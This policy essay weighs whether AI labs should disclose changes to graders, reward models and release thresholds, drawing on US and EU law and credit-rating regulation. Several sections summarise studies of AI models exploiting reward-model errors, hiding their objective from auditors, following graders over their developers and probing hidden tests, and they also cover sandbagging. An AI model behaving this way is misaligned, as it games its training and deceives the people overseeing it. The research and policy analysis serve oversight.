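A lab's staff know its graders and can tune a model to them whether or not the graders are public. Secrecy therefore gives no protection against the people with the most to gain from gaming a test. It protects only against outsiders, such as rival labs that report scores on the same test. An outside body that runs its own tests has good reason to hide the tasks from labs, but requiring labs to disclose changes to their own graders wouldn't reveal those tasks.

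Publishing grading details can matter when several companies use the same test. Other developers can use OpenAI's published penalty for long answers to health questions to calculate how many points they could gain by training their models to write less. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the shorter answers leave out. Students who know that examiners deduct marks for missing units learn to write the units, as the examiners wanted, but students who have the answer sheet learn much less. Publishing a criterion does the most harm when a model can meet it without having the quality it is meant to measure.

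A developer can also tune a model to score low on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at 60% of any group of tasks, and that scoring 50 or more on a 100-task test requires extra safeguards. If the developer trains the model to fail 20 particular tasks on the test, its expected score falls from 60 to 48, although its other abilities are unchanged. On 100 new tasks, it would score about 60 again. The useful precaution is therefore to hide some tasks from the staff who train the model. Publicly noting that a grader change in May cut scores by eight points would not reveal any task.

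### A model that read about its graders' errors

The second route doesn't require anyone to cheat. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model that learned about reward models from text and then exploited what it had learned. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense, and lower scores to answers that advised seeing a doctor.

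The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that discussed these errors, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 errors. They held back the other five by removing examples where any of them could have come up and giving no reward for exploiting them.

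The model began to exploit those five as well. One was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself, which the model had read about but never practised. Reading the documents had barely changed its behaviour. It exploited the five errors more often only after the researchers started rewarding it for exploiting the others. A model that received the same training without having read the documents exploited the five errors much less.

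The researchers also gave the model new information while it was working. They showed it several news articles, including one reporting that reward models had an odd preference for code blocks, then asked about another article, on solar panels. The model sometimes put its answer in a pointless code block. It followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of other groups, such as mathematicians. The original model, and the version that had only read the documents, showed almost no such difference. A lab could try to filter its change log out of its training data, but a model with this habit might still find the log when searching the web.

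These documents only partly resemble a change log. They described specific errors as still present, in many forms, and the researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting most of them. A lab's log would more often name an error after the lab had fixed it. An entry such as "our reward model overrated recipes with chocolate, so we replaced it" gives the next model little to exploit, unless the fix was incomplete or another lab's reward model has the same flaw. The study is a better reason to withhold known errors that a lab hasn't fixed than ones it has. Labs don't deliberately reward 47 errors, but the goblin case at OpenAI shows that they can reward one for months without noticing.

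### What the auditors needed to see

Marks and colleagues built this model to test auditors. They also trained it to hide its objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong.

| Team | What it could use | Found the objective? | Combined working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | The model's weights and training data | Yes | 31 hours |
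| 3 | The same, but without one type of tool for examining the model's internal workings | Yes | 10 hours |
| 4 | Only the ability to send the model prompts | No | More than 70 hours |

The successful teams all found the synthetic documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in one of the collections they received. Teams 1 and 2 looked at which internal features became active as the model processed suspicious text. Team 3 never used the weights, so the training data probably mattered more than access to the model's internals. The team found the documents partly by luck, because a fictional name from one part of the data also appeared in a synthetic document. But it had also got the model to mention reward models, and was about to search the data for that phrase.

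The result is a good reason to show auditors training data as well as a list of changes, which is more than Anthropic's policy guarantees its outside reviewers. A list alone would still have some value. Team 4 noticed strange habits in the model but couldn't rule out that someone had trained each one into it directly. An accurate account of what the lab had rewarded might have ruled that out and narrowed the search.

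It is harder to say how often auditors would succeed with a real model. The task was easier than it would be if a bad habit had come from many small influences, because a few documents stated the key facts outright. But it was harder in another way, because the model had been trained to keep its objective secret, which few labs would do. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and experience.

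### Whether models side with their graders

Marks and colleagues had to train their model to please reward models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning for ordinary abilities can have a similar effect. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A belief here means information the model acts on as if it were true.

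This is hard to measure because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows either one will act the same way. The researchers therefore trained models to believe that the two conflicted. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on abilities and included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on synthetic documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

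| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader rather than the company training it. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, while their choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law changed little.

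The 87% figure is weaker evidence against disclosure than it seems, because the late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. Information about a grader that rewards finishing the task did not make the model less honest, but information about a grader that rewards honesty made it far more honest. If a lab published "we now reward honesty more strongly", a model like this might behave better whenever it expected a grader to be checking. But the lab could then learn little from the model's good results on honesty tests about what it does when it expects no check.

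The experiment is an extreme simulation of a change log. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, or roughly 20 million tokens, on a single difference between what its grader rewarded and what its developer wanted. The researchers also dropped two standard steps that keep a model from focusing too much on such material. Even so, the copies often failed to recall it in some tasks. A real log entry might be three sentences long, with a few articles about it. It would also usually describe a grader that rewards what the lab wants, in which case a reward-seeking model would do as the lab intended. An entry is risky when it reveals a gap between what the grader rewards and what the lab wants.

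The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model with this kind of training will seek its grader's approval.

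Hiding graders from the public also doesn't hide them from models. Højmark and colleagues found that both versions of o3 looked for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts on some tests. They also cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. Throughout reinforcement learning, a model can learn what earns a high score from the grader's feedback, even if the lab publishes nothing about the grader. A published description would help a model most where it gets little feedback, for instance on a safety test that the lab never uses for training.

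### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If models become more inclined to seek reward, each detail about a grader will matter more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for working out which pressures make a trait more common in training. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

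If a model gets 100 practice attempts at each kind of task, it can practise working out what the grader rewards 1,000 times with ten kinds of task and 100,000 times with 1,000 kinds. In both cases, it gets only 100 attempts to learn the tricks of each kind. The post's conclusion assumes that thinking about reward helps on average, and that this skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Its author warned against taking the details too seriously.

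A second paper shows more exactly how a habit can spread when nobody meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works through a small simulated case in which each possible output has a fixed trait score, s. In one training step, the average score T changes by

T(after) − T(before) = Cov(ω, s)

Here ω is the factor by which the step multiplies an output's probability, and the covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 10% of outputs involve reasoning about the grader, and one step makes those outputs 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.05, and their share rises to 15%. If such reasoning earns no extra reward and doesn't tend to accompany anything that does, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 10%.

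None of this work tests published documents, so it is only indirect evidence about a change log. It suggests that an accurate description of a grader's blind spots could do harm, because reasoning about the grader would raise a model's score more often, and training would then reinforce that reasoning faster. A note that a grader was replaced on 3 May wouldn't help a model earn a higher score.

### Tests that could help attackers

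Even if a grader's instructions revealed nothing about how to do dangerous work, an attacker who lacks the expertise to recognise good answers could use a working copy of the grader to pick them out.

An attacker could use a grader to find the working procedures among a model's attempts. Suppose 5% of the attempts work. An attacker who can't tell which ones work and picks one at random has a 5% chance of success. With 50 independent attempts and a perfect grader, the chance of finding one that works rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An imperfect grader would still help. If it passed every working procedure and only a tenth of the faulty ones, about 34% of the procedures it passed would work. An attacker could also use the grader as a reward signal to train another model.

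In computer security tests, the grader may be a short program that checks whether the model got into a system it was supposed to be locked out of, and publishing that rule helps nobody. The sensitive parts are instead the model's successful attack and the target, if it contains a flaw that its owner hasn't fixed. Most of the reason for secrecy disappears once enough people have installed the fix, whereas knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't become safer to publish in this way.

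Labs also use models to screen users' requests for signs of misuse, and disclosing changes to these filters requires more care than disclosing changes to a test. The reason for a change can be more dangerous to publish than the rest of the entry. If a lab says it made the filter less strict on chemistry homework, attackers learn little that they couldn't find out with a few trial questions. But if it explains that the filter misses requests split across several conversations, attackers can exploit that gap until the lab fixes it.

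### How much detail is too much

The claim that disclosure defeats a grader's purpose treats very different disclosures as one. A lab can describe the same change at five levels of detail:

| Level | Example | Risk from publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| That a change occurred | "We replaced the grader for this test on 3 May." | Very low |
| Its direction and reason | "The new grader is stricter, because the old one passed procedures that would fail in a laboratory." | Low, unless the reason reveals a weakness that still exists |
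| Its effect on scores | "The same answers now score 48 instead of 56." | Very low |
| The grading criteria | "We subtract points for answers over 2,000 characters." | Varies: low for many ordinary qualities, high for the steps of a dangerous task |
| The grader itself | The full prompt, program or reward model, perhaps with tasks and answers | High while the lab still uses it, and lasting if it contains dangerous knowledge |

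Marks and colleagues gave models information at the fourth level, about what graders reward, and so did Højmark and colleagues. Neither study is a reason to hide the date of a change or its effect on scores. Both are evidence against publishing a grader's uncorrected errors, even if a lab mentions them only to explain a change. They are weaker evidence against publishing sound criteria, because a model that follows a sound criterion mostly does what the lab wants.

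The case against publishing the grader itself depends less on these experiments, because anyone with a working copy can test thousands of answers and keep those that score higher than they should, without knowing the grader's errors in advance. Another objection, when the grader is a reward model, is that publishing it could reveal trade secrets.

Disclosing a grader only after the lab has retired it would reduce the risk of gaming, though it wouldn't make dangerous instructions safe to publish. The benefit is limited because a lab may train a new reward model on many of the same human judgments as the old one. If the people who made those judgments preferred flattering answers, both reward models will probably overrate flattery, and someone who studied the old one carefully could learn how to exploit the new one.

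## What current law requires labs to disclose

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a lab to tell the public when it replaces a grader or a reward model. California regulates labs' safety frameworks, and New York soon will, so both states' laws cover some changes to release thresholds. The EU's rules also cover how labs score tests and train models, but labs report most of the detail to a regulator rather than the public.

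### California's 30-day rule

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The main duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.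 A change that makes a chatbot flatter its users would normally fall outside this definition.

The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the company chooses the thresholds. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law doesn't define "material". The term surely covers raising a threshold from 50 to 60 but not correcting a spelling mistake. An edit like Anthropic's in May 2025 is harder to classify. It widened the group of employees whose thefts the company's security didn't have to stop, and the company called it minor. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only to those that determine which models and developers the law covers.

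The 30-day period also starts when the lab makes the change. A lab could weaken a required safeguard on 1 March, release a model that relies on the weaker version on 3 March, and explain the change on 31 March. Nobody outside the lab would have had a chance to object before the release. The lab has to justify the modification, but it doesn't have to list the differences or say which ones weaken a commitment. One paragraph about the largest change might be enough, which may help explain why Zhu found so many changes missing from companies' explanations.

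Developers must also publish a report by the time they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Each company describes in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The law doesn't require the company to disclose how it scored its tests or whether the scoring has changed.

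California law is clearer about what counts as a release. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release to a few companies can therefore count, which avoids the ambiguity critics found in Anthropic's phrase "public deployment".

### When silence about a grader could be illegal

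California's ban on misleading statements comes closest to a rule about graders. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

In the earlier invented example, the old model scored 47 with the old grader and the new model scored 48 with a stricter one. If the lab wrote that the two models are about equally dangerous while its staff knew that the old grader gave the new model 56, the statement would look misleading. If the lab printed only the 48, California's attorney general would have to argue that leaving out the change of grader misled readers, which is probably harder to prove. If the lab never ran both graders on the same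 answers, it could more easily claim good faith. The ban therefore gives cautious labs a reason to disclose comparisons they have made, but it also gives cynical labs a reason not to run both graders.

Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The law's whistleblower protection may do more to expose hidden changes. Companies can't lawfully punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting suspected violations to the attorney general. This might well protect someone who runs tests for dangerous abilities, but it might not protect someone who adjusts reward signals. California's general whistleblower law would still apply to that person.

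When companies publish the required documents, they may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These requirements apply only to information in documents that the law makes companies publish, so they don't cover a grader change that a lab never had to disclose.

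California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, and officials have no automatic right to see the graders or answers behind the summaries.

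Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The training errors that let graders read chains of thought at Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to fit any of these, so the rule probably wouldn't require either company to report them.

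### New York's law from January 2027

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the text that legislators passed in 2025 with one much closer to California's law. Both laws have the same cut-offs for computing power and revenue and the same 30-day rule, and neither defines "material modification". Their provisions on redactions and misleading statements are nearly identical.

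The differences mostly make New York's law stricter:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must contain | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the company "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Schedule for confidential risk summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the regulator accepts |
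| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The words "in detail" could affect whether a company has to disclose a change to a release threshold. A company that describes its approach in a few general sentences can change the threshold without making those sentences untrue. If New York's regulator requires enough detail to include the threshold, the company would have to edit its framework whenever it changed the threshold, and the 30-day rule would probably apply.

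The law creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The examples include providing information about the aftermath of incidents and sending frameworks to the office, but the list is open-ended. The office could therefore plausibly require a log of changes to graders without a new law, though a company might challenge a rule that closely regulated its training methods.

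Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement listing the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and renew it after any "material change". The statement doesn't cover the company's models, so it won't serve as a log of changes to them. A more useful provision makes these developers share the cost of running the office, which could help the state hire people who understand the reports.

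### What the EU's rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, began on 2 August 2026.

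The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code is stricter than California about changes to frameworks. For "any update", material or not, a company that has signed the Code must write a change log that gives the date and version number and describes how and why it changed the framework. Within five business days of approving the update, the company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, unredacted access to the updated framework.

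Signatories also have less freedom to make their thresholds vague. They must define measurable tiers of risk for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Because harmful manipulation is on that list, a signatory can't leave persuasion out of its risk assessments entirely, though OpenAI had dropped it from its own framework about three months before the Commission published the Code.

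The public gets much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't clearly require them to publish the change log. They must approve a framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but the Code's rule on later updates doesn't repeat this deadline, so a last-minute edit may be possible.

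A company must also give the AI Office a detailed report by the time it launches a model. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The report describes how the company ran and scored each relevant test, and how the scores compare across versions of the model. The company doesn't have to say whether it scored the previous model differently. Officials could find this out by comparing two reports, if both describe the grader in enough detail.

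The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. In the invented example, the two graders disagree about at least eight of the 100 answers. If they disagree about exactly eight, five random samples have only a 35% chance of including any of them. Even if the samples included one, officials might not notice the disagreement unless they knew how the old grader had marked that answer. The right to ask for more samples is therefore more useful than the minimum of five.

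Companies must update a report, with a change log, when they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety has been materially weakened. This can happen when further post-training materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, or when there is evidence that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before making the change available. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report every six months anyway.

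A faulty grader would therefore trigger an update if it had made a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's goblin reward almost certainly wouldn't have triggered one. Training errors involving the chain of thought are harder to judge, because the answer depends on how much the company's safety case relied on reading the model's reasoning. The Code lists a less readable chain of thought as an example of something companies should report if it affects whether safeguards work. This gives officials a reason to ask for more information about a model like GPT-6 Astra than the public received.

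### What a model is "designed to optimise for"

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has rules that plausibly cover reward signals. *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Unlike the Code, the annex is binding. Providers must keep the documentation up to date (European Commission, 2025, the Code's transparency chapter) and give it to the AI Office on request (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

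An official could reasonably expect a description of what a model optimises for to include the reward signals. But a company might answer that its model optimises for "helpful, honest and safe responses", which would be true of many models and would remain true after the company replaced its reward model or doubled the weight on user approval. The Annex also requires companies to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". This could conceivably include the weights in a reward, but in machine learning "parameters" usually means the numbers inside the model itself. Companies have to provide all this only "as applicable" and in a way that suits the model's size and risk.

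For systemic-risk models, the Annex also requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies, including criteria and metrics. The Code also calls for a high-level account of how the model's training differs from that of the company's other models on the market. This is the closest current rules come to a release-by-release comparison of reward signals. A company could satisfy it with a sentence such as "we replaced the reward model for honesty", or might omit the replacement if it seemed too minor for a high-level account.

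Much of what labs disclose depends on whether the AI Office asks good questions. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought the office's staff were exceptional but too few. In July 2025 they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

### Two documents, only one of them for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now separate the documents they use to comply with the law from their more detailed voluntary policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements. OpenAI added a compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework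 separate. OpenAI promises a change log within 30 days of revising the governance framework.

Keeping some rules in a voluntary policy, separate from the legal document, can let a company change an important rule without triggering the legal duty to explain the change. Suppose a lab promises in its legal document to "test whether models can significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and apply suitable safeguards". Under its voluntary policy, a model needs those safeguards if it scores at least 50 out of 100. If the lab raises the number to 60, the legal document stays accurate and needs no edit. If both rules had been in the legal document, the lab would almost certainly have had to publish a justification.

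Keeping two documents lets a company try out an ambitious commitment without risking a fine if it proves unworkable, so the company has less reason to keep its promises vague. Anthropic also commits to publishing a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, while the law allows 30 days. But Anthropic could drop that commitment, whereas only the state can relax the legal deadline.

Calling a policy voluntary also may not take it outside California's law. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both companies' voluntary policies seem to fit that description. The attorney general could argue that each company's voluntary policy is part of its framework. The companies could reply that the law calls for each of them to publish a particular document as its framework, and that they have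 done so.

The ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers any claim a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer could break the law by advertising a voluntary policy it had secretly stopped following. Changing the policy openly would avoid that problem, and the ban wouldn't require the developer to explain why it made the change.

### The White House accord

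On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team verify that these controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

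The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for standards on internal controls and for reviews by the companies' boards. The minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, according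 to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

None of the four layers explicitly covers changes to thresholds, graders or reward models. An auditor judging whether a lab's controls work would have good reason to ask about its graders, because a faulty grader can hide the ability the lab is monitoring. The January standards could explicitly require labs to keep a list of changes for the auditor. But under the accord, reports go to the company's board, so the public might learn nothing from even a thorough audit.

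### Challenges to the state laws

The Trump administration has also opposed state regulation of AI. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself. Federal preemption, where federal law overrides state law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, and courts decide how far it reaches.

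SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The second exception could matter for labs with military or intelligence contracts, since their terms might prevent a disclosure that California would otherwise require.

A company could also argue that a disclosure law violates its right to free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media company X challenged a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

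American courts are usually more tolerant of laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products than of laws that make them express opinions. A lab would be disclosing a plain fact if it reported that it replaced a grader on 3 May and that the same answers now score 48 instead of 56. Its justification for why a weaker safeguard leaves the risk acceptable is closer to an opinion. If a court applied the reasoning in X's case to AI labs, California's duty to justify changes could be more vulnerable than a duty to list them. The comparison is limited because X's case concerned judgments about users' speech, while a lab's safety rules concern its own product.

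In December 2025, xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. It argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak. The trade-secret claim would be weaker against SB 53, which allows companies to redact trade secrets, and stronger against a law that made labs publish their reward models or the exact weights of their reward signals.

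### Which changes each rule covers

The table assumes that a change has no other legal consequence, such as making an earlier public statement misleading.

| Rule | Release thresholds | Graders used in testing | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Yes, if the change is material and in the legal framework. The public gets the new text and a justification within 30 days | No | No |
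| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, on the same terms as California | No, but the regulator might add a duty | No, but the regulator might add a duty |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Yes, for any change to the framework. The AI Office gets access within five business days | Partly. The AI Office learns how the company scored its tests, but not necessarily what changed | Partly. The AI Office gets a high-level account of how training differs between models |
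| EU AI Act, Annex XI, binding | Not directly | Partly. The AI Office can request the criteria and metrics | Partly. The AI Office can request a description of what the model is designed to optimise for |
| White House accord, voluntary | Not explicitly | Not explicitly, though an auditor may ask | Not explicitly, though an auditor may ask |

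## What a disclosure rule would need to specify

A rule could require labs to publish a short notice of each important change and show the dangerous or commercially valuable details only to a regulator or auditor. Labs could still choose their own tests and change them without permission, but they could no longer decide alone what to record. People who want a public record of changes, people who prefer confidential reports and many people at the labs could all support this rule.

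A disclosure rule would need to specify which changes count as important, when labs must report them, who sees which details, and who checks that a lab's log of changes is complete. Regulators have already had to settle these questions for credit rating agencies.

### What credit rating agencies have to disclose

Credit rating agencies score bonds and borrowers on how likely they are to repay, and revise their scoring methods. After the 2008 financial crisis, an official US inquiry blamed them for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds (Carrier Management, 2013), and Congress increased oversight of the agencies.

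The European rules are stricter than the American ones. Article 8 of the EU regulation, reproduced by ESMA (the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises the agencies), requires an agency to publish any proposed material change to a method, explain its reasons and the likely effects, and give people a month to comment. Once it adopts the change, the agency must immediately announce which ratings the change may affect, review those ratings within six months and revise any that need it. If it finds an error in a method, or in how it applied one, it must immediately tell ESMA and the organisations it rated. It must also publish the error if ratings were affected.

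The American rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020), requires each rating agency to have policies for promptly publishing material changes, the reasons for them, and how likely they are to alter current ratings. The agency must also announce significant errors that may alter ratings, and its board must approve its methods. The agency only has to consider consulting the public before a change.

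Rating agencies rate other organisations' debts and have to publish their methods, while an AI lab tests its own models and sometimes has good reason to keep its methods secret. But both have an interest in the result and can change it by changing the method.

### Which changes count as material

The simplest definition of a material change is any edit. A second definition covers only changes that could alter a past or pending release decision, and a third covers changes that move a score by more than a set amount, which is five points in the table. The table applies each definition to a lab that requires extra safeguards at a score of 50.

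| Definition | A new grader changes a score from 56 to 48 | A new grader changes a score from 52 to 49 | The lab makes 400 small adjustments in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit | Report | Report | Report all 400 |
| Could alter a decision | Report | Report | Report the few that could |
| Moves a score by at least five points | Report | Don't report | Report only the large ones |

If a rule defines every edit as a change, labs have no discretion over what to disclose, but readers would struggle to find the important edits. That definition suits a lab's internal records better than a public log.

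A numerical cut-off for disclosure is easy to check, but it can miss a small shift in scores that takes a model below the release threshold. A lab could also split an eight-point change into two four-point changes to stay under the cut-off. And the total score can stay the same even if the old and new graders disagree about many answers.

The definition based on decisions comes closest to what readers care about, but someone has to judge whether a change "could" have mattered. The Board of Appeal of the European Supervisory Authorities interpreted this kind of wording broadly in *Scope Ratings GmbH against The European Securities and Markets Authority* (2020). Scope, a German rating agency, published a method in 2015 for rating covered bonds, which are bank debt backed by a separate pool of assets. The method required analysts to examine the asset pool every time, but they skipped this step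 in 559 of the 622 ratings they issued. In July 2016 Scope adopted a new version that dropped the step for bonds that could get the top rating without it. Scope did not consult the public or notify ESMA.

ESMA investigated after a complaint and fined Scope €640,000 in May 2020, nearly four years after the change. Scope argued that it had only clarified its existing practice and that no rating had changed. The board agreed with ESMA that the change was material because it could have affected a rating, whether or not it did. It also found Scope negligent, partly because the agency had no written procedure for deciding which changes were material. The board held that Scope did not cure the breach by mentioning the missing analysis in its press releases.

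The board thought Scope should have written such a foreseeable exception into its method from the start. The same criticism applies to xAI's late exemption for coding models. Labs may also need clearer procedures. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, material updates to the document go to a board committee, but OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an update material.

European bank regulators rely more on numerical thresholds. Many banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and the lower the estimate, the less capital they need. A bank needs approval before changing a model if the change would lower its total risk-weighted lending by at least 1.5%, or the risk-weighted value of the loans the model covers by at least 15%. *Changes to the IRB approach not considered material* (2014) requires two months' notice for smaller changes that lower the risk-weighted value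 of those loans by at least 5%. Banks can report many changes below that level afterwards.

The regulators also listed many kinds of change that always needed approval. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) says that, as a result, banks sent in so many requests that supervisors had less time for their own investigations, and banks had to wait too long to improve their models. The draft would still require approval for a few fundamental changes, such as a complete redesign, but would use the numerical tests for most others. Banks would have to assess related modifications together, so they couldn't avoid a threshold by splitting a change.

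A rule for graders could require a lab to report any change that could alter a past or pending decision, moves a score by at least five points, or makes the old and new graders disagree on at least ten answers in 100. The lab would always have to report a new pass mark, a replacement grader or weaker testing conditions. The numbers are debatable, but the lab shouldn't be able to choose them after seeing the results.

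Numerical tests work badly for reward models, because two reward models have no common scale. A list of material changes would work better. ESMA's *Questions and Answers On the CRA Regulation* (2023) includes a change in the weight given to different factors among its examples of material changes. A similar list for labs could include adding or removing a reward signal, substantially changing a signal's weight, and letting a grader see the chain of thought. Labs would apply the list once per release.

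### When disclosure is due

Rating agencies in the EU have to wait a month for comments before they adopt a change. A lab that releases a model every two months and replaces a grader each time would spend half its schedule waiting. A month is more reasonable for written release thresholds, because labs revise them less often and critics have objected most to edits made just before a release. Labs could make a threshold stricter without waiting.

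For graders and reward signals, a deadline tied to the release decision would work better than a fixed period after the change, such as California's 30 days. The lab could replace a grader at any time, but would have to report the change to its auditor two weeks before release and publish the notice with the system card. An auditor who learned of the change only after release could explain a mistake but would be too late to prevent it. The fixed period would be enough for changes that don't affect a pending release.

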